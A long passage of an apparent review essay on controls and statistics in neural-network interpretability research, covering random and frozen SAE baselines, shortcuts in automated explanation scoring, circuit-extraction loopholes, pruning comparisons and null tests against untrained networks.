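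The researchers compared a full SAE with a frozen version 30 times on each measure, across two models and three layers. The full SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. With three training runs per version, the remaining comparisons are too small to show that the scores are equal. The baselines arguably come surprisingly close to the full SAEs, but they don't generally match them.

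### Recovering features that are already known

Gemma's true features are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each sample by adding about 20 of them at different strengths. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, so its settings matched the data, which nobody can ensure for a real model. The researchers then compared each true feature with the most similar direction in the SAE.

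In the first version, every feature was equally common. Three of the four SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a match with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for every sample, whereas BatchTopK applies its limit to a whole batch, so the number can vary between samples. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit allows fewer alternative solutions that reconstruct well from the wrong directions.

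The second version was more realistic, with a few common features and many rare ones. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages give very rare and common features equal weight. Under the paper's settings, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times any feature is active, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. TopK therefore missed mostly features that hardly ever appear, which may be impossible to learn from so few examples. The other three failed more seriously, missing features responsible for almost half of the activity.

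TopK recovered about five times as many features as the other designs at the same explained variance, so equal explained variance is not evidence that two SAEs have found the same number of features.

The same reasoning applies to the frozen baselines on Gemma. When an SAE with restricted directions scores nearly as well as a full one, a high score on that measure can't be evidence of learned directions. But the full SAE may still have found more of the model's real features, because its score would not necessarily be higher if it had. Korznikov and colleagues accept this, and describe their findings as a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs". Even a real feature may matter little to the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues point out that a network need not use a feature that people can describe well.

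Korznikov and colleagues don't apply this reasoning consistently. They infer that TopK's success on artificial data came from the simplified setup, because its frozen versions also came close to the full version on Gemma. But if these measures can't detect whether an SAE has recovered the features, near-equal scores can't show that TopK failed to recover them. A separate artificial benchmark, in which features are correlated as they are in real text, provides better evidence. With 20 latents active, the average similarity between a true feature and its best match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other designs. TopK therefore kept its advantage in a more realistic test, though its recovery was far from perfect.

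### Scoring without the description

The frozen baselines still went through a normal scoring test. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asked how well a simple rule could do on such a test without using the description or even the words in the passages.

Chen mainly examined fuzzing, the test with marked tokens, using results from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents and their scores. A typical run has 20 passages in which the latent is active and five in which it is not.

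The number of marked tokens is a clue to whether a passage is active. In an active passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage. An inactive passage has no activations, so the software marks tokens at random. The number it marks is the average number of tokens with any activation per active passage, rounded up. More tokens have some activation than reach the 30% threshold, so inactive passages usually get more marks.

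In the passage "please don't stop now", a latent might have an activation of 1 on "don't", 10 on "stop" and 2 on "now". Only "stop" reaches the threshold of 3, so this passage gets one mark. But the number of marks on inactive passages is based on how many tokens have any activation in the active ones. Here that is three, so if the other active passages are similar, every inactive passage gets three marks. In "the bus stop was empty today", they might fall on "the", "stop" and "empty". Anyone who knows how the software works can see the three marks and answer "no" without knowing what the latent responds to. In one real run, every inactive passage had two marks and every active passage had one, so counting marks gave the right answer for all 25.

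Chen applied the counting rule to 1,001 stored runs covering 500 latents of GPT-2. The rule's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on active and inactive passages, was 0.969. The language models that originally scored the same passages averaged 0.838.

Chen gave the rule an advantage by supplying the number of marks on inactive passages. Under a second rule, which doesn't use that number, the answer is "no" for whichever passages have the most marks in the run. This rule scored 0.905. Chen had found it after looking at the data, so he fixed it before testing it on 500 new latents, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. On a smaller set of 27 runs from Gemma, its advantage was too uncertain to confirm.

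This does not show that the language models were counting marks, so Chen tested it by changing the marks on the inactive passages to follow the same pattern as those on the active ones. The counting rule's score fell to chance (0.499), but Llama 3.1 70B's score moved by only 0.001 from 0.861, so that model's score evidently did not come from counting marks. A second model, Gemma 3 27B, scored slightly higher after the change, though a quarter of its answers were in an unusable format.

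Simulation scoring also has a shortcut, because a predictor can score well from token position alone. Neuronpedia cuts most of its stored GPT-2 passages so that the strongest activation is in the middle, and 91% of the active passages peak on the central token. On a set of 49 latents, a rule that always predicts activity only on that token had a correlation of about 0.72 with the real activations. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, scored only 0.478 when given the descriptions.

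For a fairer test, Chen cut new passages with the peak at a random position, which reduced the central-token rule's score to 0.003. Jev's correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them so that each latent had a description written for another. The correlation for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, fell from 0.194 to 0.019 in the same test. Both models' scores therefore depended on the content of the descriptions.

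A shuffled description is a good control for the scoring step, but it can't show whether a score reflects anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues found a latent for the word "vegetables" in a network with random weights, and its description would easily outscore one borrowed from another latent.

Shortcuts of this kind could also have changed which latents or dictionaries rank highest. To test this, Chen ranked the 49 latents by Jev's scores on the stored passages and again by Jev's scores on the new ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. Under criteria fixed in advance, the test did not show that the shortcut had reordered the latents, so it does not show that published rankings are wrong.

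They have not been shown to be right either. Chen planted an artificial position clue in half of the latents, and the test detected no harm in any of 200 trials. The clue raised the scores but hardly changed the order, so the test had little to detect, and whether it can detect a real reordering is unknown. In one published comparison, a dictionary of 131,000 latents scored 0.03 higher than one of 16,000. When Chen rescored the pair with Llama 3.1 70B, the smaller dictionary came out slightly ahead with or without the shortcut, but the difference was within the noise.

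### Patterns in random directions

People are also good at finding patterns that have little to do with the unit under study. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns a sentence into 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron. For 25 random neurons, they collected the ten sentences with the highest activation. They did the same for 33 random directions, each a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers. As a baseline, they drew 29 random sets of ten sentences.

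Two people examined each set for a shared pattern, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which collection of text the sentences came from, but not whether the set was random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Individual neurons | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Random directions | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The samples are too small to rule out a modest difference between neurons and random directions. But the patterns were also about equally strong, averaging 6.8 matching sentences out of ten for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. The figure for random sentences was low, so the people weren't simply finding patterns everywhere.

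Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT represents sentences with similar content by similar numbers, so they form clusters. The sentences furthest along any direction are likely to come from the same cluster and to have something in common. BERT was trained, so this isn't an untrained control, and the clusters may well reflect something it learned. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore evidence that BERT groups similar sentences together, but not that the chosen neuron is a meaningful unit.

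A neuron's apparent meaning also changed with the text. For one neuron, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from one set of Wikipedia sentences were historical statements that began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each of the four text collections occupies a different region of BERT's space, so a different cluster of sentences lies furthest along the same direction. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. Someone who looked at only one collection would have had no reason to doubt the explanation they found there.

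### How much the pipeline changes the score

An automatic score can also vary with the text and with several other choices that researchers often treat as details. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the sample of passages, the model that wrote the descriptions, and the wording of each description, one at a time. They used SAEs on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, with up to about 270 latents per experiment. To vary the sample, they drew ten passages at random from the 100 that most activated the latent, and repeated this five times.

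Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

The variance between latents is how much their scores really differ. The variance within latents is how much the same latent's score changes between runs. If the first is 0.03 and the second is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. If the second is 0.09 instead, the ICC is 0.25, and a latent's score in one run is a poor guide to its score in the next. Van der Ben and colleagues count 0.75 as good and anything below 0.5 as poor. An estimated ICC can be slightly negative when the true value is close to zero.

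The results for Pythia were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Sample of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Rewording a description made little difference to simulation and detection scores, but changing the passages made the scores for individual latents almost useless. Some of the variation between corpora may be real, since a latent for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. However, scores also disagreed between two corpora of general web text, where this explanation is less convincing. It doesn't apply at all to variation between samples of passages, because the samples differ only by chance.

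The effect can be large. For one latent, five samples of passages led to nearly identical descriptions and a detection score of 0.650 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking that the descriptions agree would not have revealed this variation.

The simulation results may be unusually bad, though. The original method predicts an activation for every token, but the prompt that van der Ben and colleagues print calls for one number per passage, so each correlation was probably calculated from only a few points. The average simulation score for Pythia also ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five samples. Averaging over about 240 latents should mostly cancel out chance differences between them, so something about each sample probably affected most latents in the same way.

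The low ICCs for fuzzing need a different caution, because scores differed little between latents. Average fuzzing scores for Pythia were only between 0.53 and 0.57, barely above chance. With so little variance, even a small amount of noise produces a low ICC. The low ICCs are a fair criticism of the fuzzing test as it was run, but a version with a wider spread of scores could be more reliable.

They also estimated how much of the total variation came from each source. The SAE's design accounted for at most 3% in seven of the eight combinations of model and measure, and for 15% in the other, detection on Apertus. The corpus and the sample of passages together accounted for well over half in most cases. These estimates are approximate, because the experiments did not cover every combination of choices, and latents in different SAEs have no one-to-one match. Even so, when two papers report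 different scores for two SAE designs, the difference may come mainly from the passages they used.

The study tested whether scores are repeatable. Even perfectly repeatable scores might not measure interpretability, since they could come entirely from single-word latents in a random network. But scores that change with the sample can't support conclusions about particular latents. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring latents in one sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as two random selections would, so a paper's list of its most interpretable latents may be largely due to chance in sampling.

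## Do the gains from sparse training survive controls?

Researchers who train image models faced a similar question some years earlier. They wanted a network to summarise a picture as a short list of numbers, called a disentangled representation, in which each number tracks one property, such as an object's colour, size or angle. Several groups had proposed training objectives for producing one without labelled data. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello and colleagues, 2018) compared these objectives and found that random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of objective. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that the experiments included more than 12,000 networks, covering six methods, seven datasets and 50 seeds. The choice of objective explained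 only 37% of the variance in the results.

Suppose the total variance of a score is 1, with 0.37 due to the objective and 0.63 due to seeds and settings. The true difference between two objectives would then typically be about 0.86, and the difference between two runs with the same objective about 1.12. Comparing one run of each objective could easily put the worse one ahead. Averaging ten runs per objective would reduce the typical difference due to chance to about 0.35. Locatello and colleagues also found that picking out the good runs seemed to require labels, which these methods were meant to do without. They did not find that more disentangled networks could learn later tasks from fewer examples.

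The sixteenfold difference in circuit size for weight-sparse transformers, averaged over 20 tasks, is probably too large to come from random seeds alone. How researchers measure the circuits is the more serious concern.

### Repeating the experiments on stories

In February 2026, a researcher in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic published a replication of the work by Gao and colleagues. The new models learned from simple English stories instead of Python code, and the researcher tested them on three tasks:

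- After an opening such as "when Rita went home," the model has to choose between "he" and "she".
- After "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", it has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name.
- At the end of a short sentence, it has to choose between a full stop and a question mark.

The researcher measured circuit size by counting nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues had counted edges, a measure that favours sparse models. By node count, the sparse models still usually had smaller circuits than the dense model on the two pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The main result therefore mostly held up, and the circuits again looked understandable.

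The replication also switched nodes off differently. Gao and colleagues held them at their average activation, but the researcher set them to zero because this usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss. In hindsight, the researcher thought that using the averages might have given more faithful circuits, though it would have taken about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing between "he" and "she".

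### A circuit for a task the model cannot do

The researcher then changed the first task's target word to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Another "when" is not a sensible continuation of "when Rita went home," but the mask search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the target word an average probability of about 95%. The ordinary version of the task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

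So the search can find a small, accurate circuit for a task the full model doesn't do. The circuit for the real task did need fewer nodes than the one for the nonsense task, which is some evidence that it reflects the model's own computation. But without the nonsense task, nobody would have known that a 30-node circuit for the real task would be no evidence of this.

A search can do this because removing nodes changes the sum of the remaining nodes' effects. Suppose that after a female name, one node raises the score for "when" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. In the full model, the two cancel. A mask that keeps the first and removes the second produces a strong preference for "when" that the full model never had. With thousands of nodes, the search can use many such pairs and larger groups. Masks can make even random networks accurate in much the same way.

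In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Siyu Zhang ran a similar test on an image classifier, using circuits trained to match the labels. The circuits had to give one class's answer for pictures of an unrelated class. They reached 92.9% accuracy on new pictures with 19% of the network's nodes. When Zhang assigned the labels at random, leaving no rule to find, accuracy was 52.5%, close to chance. A mask can evidently connect information the network already has to the wrong answer but can't easily create information the network lacks. Zhang held removed nodes at their averages instead of setting them to zero, so the problem isn't limited to zeroing nodes.

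### Nodes that change their role

If a circuit is faithful, its nodes should do the same job in the full model as in the pruned one. The researcher who ran the replication found several that didn't. One node in the second pronoun task was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full one. In the pruned model, another node seemed to carry the gender of the first name to the end of the sentence, where it lowered the probability of "him", but in the full model its activation at that point didn't depend on the first name. A third appeared to detect questions, but only in the pruned model.

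Pruning can change a node's role because it replaces most of the node's inputs with constants. The four main components of Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine. In the full model, the other 32 can carry signals that vary from one text to another. Gao and colleagues checked some nodes across ordinary code and found that some, but not all, kept a single meaning.

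A pruned circuit can also leave out part of the full model's computation. In one example, the full model chose between "he" and "she" using an attention head that attended from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended to every token equally. It still worked because the nodes that supplied its information were strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. Anyone who studied only the pruned circuit would miss how the full model finds the name.

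The clearest failure was on new prompts. For the second pronoun task, the search used only sentences with one male and one female name. Matching the pronoun to the gender of the first name fits all of these sentences, but so does choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The two rules disagree when both names are female, as in "when Mia was at the store, Rita urged", where the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him".

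The full model was right on 89% of the mixed sentences and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it must mostly follow the first rule. The researcher ran the search 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer almost no probability on same-gender sentences. They had apparently kept only the second rule, even though they came from the same model as the circuits that worked. Choosing the smallest circuit from many runs doesn't solve this, since that selects whichever rule takes fewer nodes.

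Another test gave a less certain result. The researcher ranked nodes by how much the task loss rose when each was removed, then checked how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit did poorly. But the missing nodes were often active on nearly everything, so they may only have kept the network's activations in their normal range. A person might reasonably leave such nodes out of an explanation, so the test is a questionable measure of faithfulness.

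### How normalisation amplifies a small circuit

Part of the problem comes from the normalisation step before each layer and before the final prediction. This step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. When the search removes most nodes, less gets written to the stream, so its size falls and the division makes what remains relatively larger.

Suppose 20 nodes in the full model each add 0.5 in the direction that raises the score for "she", and the stream has a size of 40. Normalisation divides the nodes' total of 10 by 40, giving a signal of 0.25. If a mask keeps only two of these nodes and removes most other activity, so that the size falls to 4, the signal is 1/4, which is also 0.25. The two nodes then appear to account for the whole signal, although they supply only a tenth of it in the full model.

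To close this loophole, the researcher saved the size from the full model on each input and used it in the pruned model. In the example, the two nodes then give 1/40, or 0.025, so the search has to keep more of the 20. Circuits became much larger at the same loss. The effect on faithfulness was less consistent. Circuits generalised better to same-gender sentences in the larger of two sparse models, but worse in the smaller one. The researcher had tuned the search separately for each case, so lucky or unlucky settings could explain the difference. Even with the normalisation held fixed, a mask can still rely on cancellations between nodes.

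### What would make the search stricter

Gao and colleagues considered whether holding nodes at their averages could make a model look more interpretable than it is. They thought this unlikely, because shifting activations away from their usual values should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is a good argument for a mask chosen without regard to performance, but the search selects masks for low loss, so it will find the unusual cases in which the shift helps.

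The researcher concluded that the results show a fault in the extraction method but leave open whether sparse training is worthwhile. If the search makes sparse and dense models look better than they are to the same degree, the ratio between their circuit sizes could still be about right. Otherwise, the ratio could be too high or too low. The researcher therefore proposed finding a better test of faithfulness, building it into the search, and then measuring again whether sparse models have smaller circuits.

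In the online discussion of the replication, a researcher who works on decomposing models' weights suggested doing this by removing a random selection of the nodes outside the circuit at each step of the search, rather than all of them. The circuit would then have to work whichever of those nodes remained. In the earlier example, the node that lowers "when" would be present on some steps and cancel its partner, so a circuit that depended on its absence would fail.

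In a stricter version, an adversary chooses the most damaging selection. The adversary needs limits too, because it could otherwise break a faithful circuit by combining small amounts of noise. The commenter's group makes it choose one selection for a whole batch of inputs, so it cannot tailor the noise to each one. The commenter thinks this kind of training also removes the need to fix the normalisation. Nobody seems to have repeated the sixteenfold comparison with an adversarial search.

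### A fine-tuned control for pruned vision models

Zhang's study of image classifiers shows how much a more careful comparison can matter. Zhang removed weights after ordinary training from vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small patches. The main pruning method, Wanda, multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. Removing 70% of the weights damages the model, so Zhang trained it for two more passes through the data to recover its accuracy.

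That extra training creates a problem for the comparison. A difference between the pruned and original models could come from pruning or from the further training. Zhang therefore gave an unpruned copy the same further training. This fine-tuned dense control isolates the effect of pruning:

| Model | Accuracy | How well neurons separate classes | Modularity of weights | Circuit size (share of nodes) |
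|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dense | 83.7% | 0.853 | 0.27 | 15.0% |
| Fine-tuned dense | 81.6% | 0.773 | 0.27 | compared separately |
| 70% of weights removed | 80.4% | 0.791 | 0.54 | 15.8% |
| 90% of weights removed | 61.5% | 0.774 | 1.03 | 15.8% |

The neuron scores measure how well the most important neurons for a class distinguish its pictures from others, where 0.5 is chance. Pruning 70% of the weights gave a score of 0.791, slightly better than the 0.773 from fine-tuning alone. Comparing the pruned model only with the original, which scored 0.853, would have wrongly suggested that pruning made the neurons worse.

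Modularity is measured here as the gap between a network's normalised cut and the average for shuffled copies, so a larger gap means more clearly separated groups. The gap doubled at 70% sparsity and did not change with fine-tuning. Much of the increase came from the positions of the zeros. When Zhang left the zeros in place and shuffled only the surviving weights, the gap at 70% was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

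### Comparing circuits at the same fidelity

Zhang found one circuit for each of 100 classes, using a learned mask much like that of Gao and colleagues. Three changes made the comparison fairer. The first was to train each circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels. The circuit is then not rewarded for correct answers where the model is wrong.

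The second change limits normalisation. In the masked network, each normalisation step divides by the stream's current size or its size in the full model, whichever is larger, so it can't amplify the surviving nodes when the stream shrinks. Zhang first tried always dividing by the full-model size, but this was unstable because holding removed nodes at their averages sometimes made the stream much larger than normal. The numbers then overflowed, and nine circuits collapsed to nothing.

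This loophole affects some models more than others. When Zhang fixed the normalisation in circuits that had been trained on labels without this limit, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points in the dense model and by 11.3 in the model with 90% of its weights removed. A comparison that ignores this difference can't separate the effects of sparsity and rescaling.

The third change was to compare circuits that reproduce their models equally well. Otherwise a circuit can look smaller just because it is less accurate. Zhang measured agreement between circuit and model with Cohen's kappa:

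κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the model and the circuit each answer "alligator" for 50 of 100 pictures, and they agree on 86. Chance agreement is 50%, so κ is (0.86 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.72. If a badly damaged model answers "alligator" for only 20 of the pictures, a circuit that always answers "something else" agrees with it 80% of the time. Chance agreement is also 80%, so κ is zero. Without correcting for chance agreement, circuits from heavily pruned models could look both small and faithful.

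For each class, Zhang found the lowest κ among the models' circuits and trimmed the other circuits until they reached the same value. For the American alligator, the original model's circuit had a κ of 0.72, and the lowest κ was 0.68. Trimming reduced the original model's circuit from 16.7% to 15.8% of the model's nodes.

Pruning did not make the circuits smaller at matched fidelity. The four models pruned with Wanda had circuits 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger than the original model's. In a separate matched comparison that included the fine-tuned control, fine-tuning added 0.24 points to circuit size and pruning 70% of the weights added another 0.58. Pruning did not make the circuits more separate from one another either. The pruned models' circuits contained about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but the rest of each network lost weights in similar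 proportion, and the circuits made up a slightly larger share of the weights that remained.

A null result like this means little if the circuits are meaningless, so Zhang tested them too. After pruning 70% of the network's weights without retraining, Zhang restored either weights inside a class's original dense circuit or the same number from elsewhere. Restoring weights inside the circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class, while restoring weights from other classes' circuits or from random groups of nodes undid at most 42%. For example, pruning reduced accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit's weights brought it back to 92%. The mask had evidently selected weights that the class depends on, which is much stronger evidence that the circuits are meaningful than a low loss in the pruned network.

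Pruning also improved the scores of saliency maps on a deletion test, but the scores for a random order improved more. The test deletes pixels in order of their supposed importance. If the map is good, the model's confidence should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the confidence curve. With 90% of the weights removed, this area fell from 0.216 to 0.084. When Zhang deleted pixels in random order instead, it fell from 0.394 to 0.093. The pruned model lost confidence whichever pixels were deleted, and its maps were hardly better than a random order.

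The results still depended on some details of the search. When the training pictures were sorted by class, the circuits of one model with 90% of its weights removed appeared 6.1 points larger than the original's, compared with 1.46 points when the pictures were shuffled. Two searches on the same model found circuits of similar size but with partly different nodes (an overlap of 0.65, where 1 would mean identical), so Zhang compared circuit sizes rather than individual nodes.

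Sheng and Fu found the same kind of problem in their proof-writing transformers. When they extracted circuits twice from one model, the top groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. This was only slightly more than the 0.75 to 0.77 overlap between random circuits of the same size, with 75% of the weights at zero. The order of importance did agree better than chance. Still, finding a circuit of the same size each time doesn't guarantee that it is the same circuit.

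### Why pruning tests something different

Zhang's result doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' result, because removing weights from a finished model is different from training with few weights. During dense training, nothing discourages a network from spreading a feature over hundreds of units. Pruning then deletes the connections that matter least, but the feature remains spread over the same units. The training after pruning kept every removed weight at zero, so the network couldn't form new connections to replace the old ones.

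Gao and colleagues trained their networks under the sparsity limit, so the networks could organise a computation around the available connections. Zhang suggests that this explains the different results, and proposes testing it by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

The two studies also differ in sparsity, with Zhang's models keeping 10% or 30% of their weights and the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues keeping about 0.1%. Recognising an alligator probably takes more of a network than matching a quotation mark, and one study measured nodes while the other measured edges. Zhang's study does show that sparse or modular weights can't be taken as evidence of simple decisions. It also gives later work on sparse training a better way to compare circuits.

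Yan and colleagues' sparse factorisation is an intermediate case, since it starts from a finished dense model but creates new units instead of keeping the old ones. They report circuits with fewer units and fewer connections when the models' losses were matched to within 0.001 before any pruning. This suggests that a dense model's existing neurons are part of the reason its circuits are larger.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether new units help even when they aren't sparse. They split the same matrices into two dense factors, which also gives new units and reproduces the original weights exactly. These dense versions did not match the sparse version's trade-off between circuit size and performance. This ties the gain to sparse connections, although counting connections will always favour units that have few of them.

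### Testing one weight at a time

Looking at single weights avoids the mask search. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether a short description could capture when a weight matters. For each weight, they gave a language model the passages where zeroing the weight changed the predictions most, and had it write 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. For example, a rule might hold wherever the current token is a digit.

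They tested each rule by switching the weight on in some places and off in others. This gives four losses. L_full is the loss of the intact model, and L_off is the loss with the weight at zero everywhere. L_in is the loss with the weight on only where the rule holds, and L_out is the loss with it on only where the rule doesn't hold. Two scores follow:

recovery = 1 − (L_in − L_full) / (L_off − L_full)

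inverse = 1 − (L_out − L_full) / (L_off − L_full)

Recovery is the share of the weight's effect that comes from the places the rule picks out, and inverse is the share that comes from everywhere else. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. The rule's overall score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75.

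A rule that holds at every token would get a perfect score without explaining anything, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also measured coverage, the share of tokens where a rule holds, and rejected rules with coverage above one half. A rule that picked tokens at random would recover a share of the effect about equal to its coverage. If it held at 40% of tokens, recovery would be about 0.4 and inverse about 0.6, for a score of 0.4. With coverage capped at one half, a random rule should score at most about 0.5.

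For example, zeroing one weight in the Python model of Gao and colleagues raises the average loss by 0.00042. The rule for this weight is that the current token is "import" or "from", the words that begin a line loading outside code. Switching the weight on only at those tokens removes the whole increase, so recovery is 100%, while switching it on only at all other tokens removes none of it, so inverse is 0%. The score is 1, and the weight evidently matters almost only at those two words.

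The rule's author had already seen the text on which it was first scored, and picking the best of 100 rules favours those that scored well by chance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested each chosen rule on new text. Their strictest measure, the robust rate, is the share of weights that passed a test on ten separate samples of new text. To pass, a weight needed an average score of at least 0.75 that was also clearly above what an uninformative rule would get, given how much the score varied between samples.

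| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (from the replication) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (from the replication) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Only the two story models are a matched pair, with the same architecture and training text. The Python model and Pythia differ in their data, tokenizer and design, so the gap between 15.0% and 0.4% can't be attributed to sparsity. Code may have more words like "import" that are easy to write a rule for. Even for the matched pair, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't report whether the two models predict equally well.

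Within that pair, the sparse model's advantage grows as the test gets stricter, from 1.6 times on the original text to 1.9 times on new text and 6.4 times on the robust measure. Many of the dense model's apparent successes were therefore due to chance features of the text. Scores were also more stable in sparse models, where about 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted across samples, compared with 47% in Pythia.

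Some of this stability may follow directly from having few weights. If a model has fifty times fewer weights, each one tends to have a larger effect, which is easier to measure. A dense weight with a tiny effect could fail the robust test because of noise, even if it had a clear role. To control for this, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim grouped weights by effect size, and the sparse models still did better within each group. But the dense models had very few weights with large effects, so the comparison is weakest in the range where the sparse models do best.

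The percentages also leave out how many weights there are to explain. About 98% of the sparse story model's weights are zero, so the 9.6% of nonzero weights that passed are roughly 0.2% of all its weights, including the zeros. In the dense model, 1.5% of all weights passed, so by this rough count it has about eight times as many interpretable weights. Its disadvantage is that about 98.5% of its weights remain unexplained, compared with less than 2% in the sparse model.

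The choice of language model changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same, so the rates are useful for comparing models but not as fixed properties of each one. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### The missing untrained control

Comparison with the dense story model can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of sparse wiring. This matters because most of the rules that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim collected test a single token, such as whether it is a digit or belongs to a short list of word fragments. In a network with so few connections, a weight may receive a strong signal from a handful of tokens even if all the values are random.

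Other weights are harder to explain in this way. One weight in the Python model helps keep the model from closing a string too early. The best rule based on the current token alone scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. A rule that could also use earlier tokens, up to eight back, scored 0.83. The weight matters mainly inside an open string, and there is no reason to expect that pattern from random values.

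No published study seems to have tested how common such weights or circuits are in an untrained sparse transformer. The nonsense task comes closest, but it tests the mask search on a trained model. More generally, no published study appears to have trained a language model to be interpretable and then run the same tests on an untrained copy with the same sparse wiring.

Such a control would take little compute compared with training a sparse model. Researchers could apply Filan's stricter shuffle, which leaves the zeros in place, to a finished sparse model. They could then run the mask search on the same tasks to see whether it succeeds and, if so, how many nodes it needs. The test of single weights would need a small change. Recovery and inverse would have to measure changes in the model's predictions instead of its loss, since zeroing a weight in a random network is about as likely to lower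 the loss as to raise it.

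## Statistics that separate learned structure from artefacts

To interpret a trained sparse transformer's score, a researcher needs the null distribution, which here is the spread of scores across many untrained networks. A single untrained copy is not enough, because random networks differ from one another, and the trained model might score higher than some and lower than others.

The 2009 salmon scan went wrong more simply, because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. A brain scan covers thousands of small regions, and the analysis tests each one separately. With a 5% threshold, about one region in twenty passes by chance, so some part of the salmon was almost certain to look responsive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the mistake on purpose by giving 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights and comparing its activations with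 whether each review was positive. Some correlations passed the 5% threshold, though they would probably not survive a correction. A harder case is a result that is far above chance and survives any correction, but that a random network would match.

### Comparing one network with many random ones

The paper's test for such cases is to run the whole analysis on the trained network and on B random ones, then count the random networks that score at least as high:

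p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks reaches the trained network's score, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If three of 100 do, p is 4/101, or 0.040. The numerator and denominator both include the trained network. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would come first among the 21 about once in 21 times. With a single random network, p can't be lower than 0.5.

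The researchers applied the test to probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property of the text from a network's activations. They compared BERT with 100 copies with new random weights. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random networks. This is probably because random layers still preserve information about which words a review contains, and a word like "awful" indicates whether the review is positive or negative.

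When the probes predicted each word's part of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cautions that the other layers still contain grammatical information. Much of it is available from the word itself, and a pass through random layers doesn't remove it.

In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. The embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45. In versions that kept these embeddings but had random layers, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the final layers. Both versions used the same embeddings, whose training produced the R² of 0.45, so the test measured only what the layers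 add.

Many interpretability objectives are designed to match each feature to one neuron. Claims about single neurons therefore need a different control, a random rotation of the activations, which keeps all their information but mixes the neurons together. If the rotated axes are as easy to describe as the original neurons, the objective has not made single neurons more interpretable than random directions. A rotation takes very little computation because the network does not need retraining.

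### Effect sizes and multiple tests

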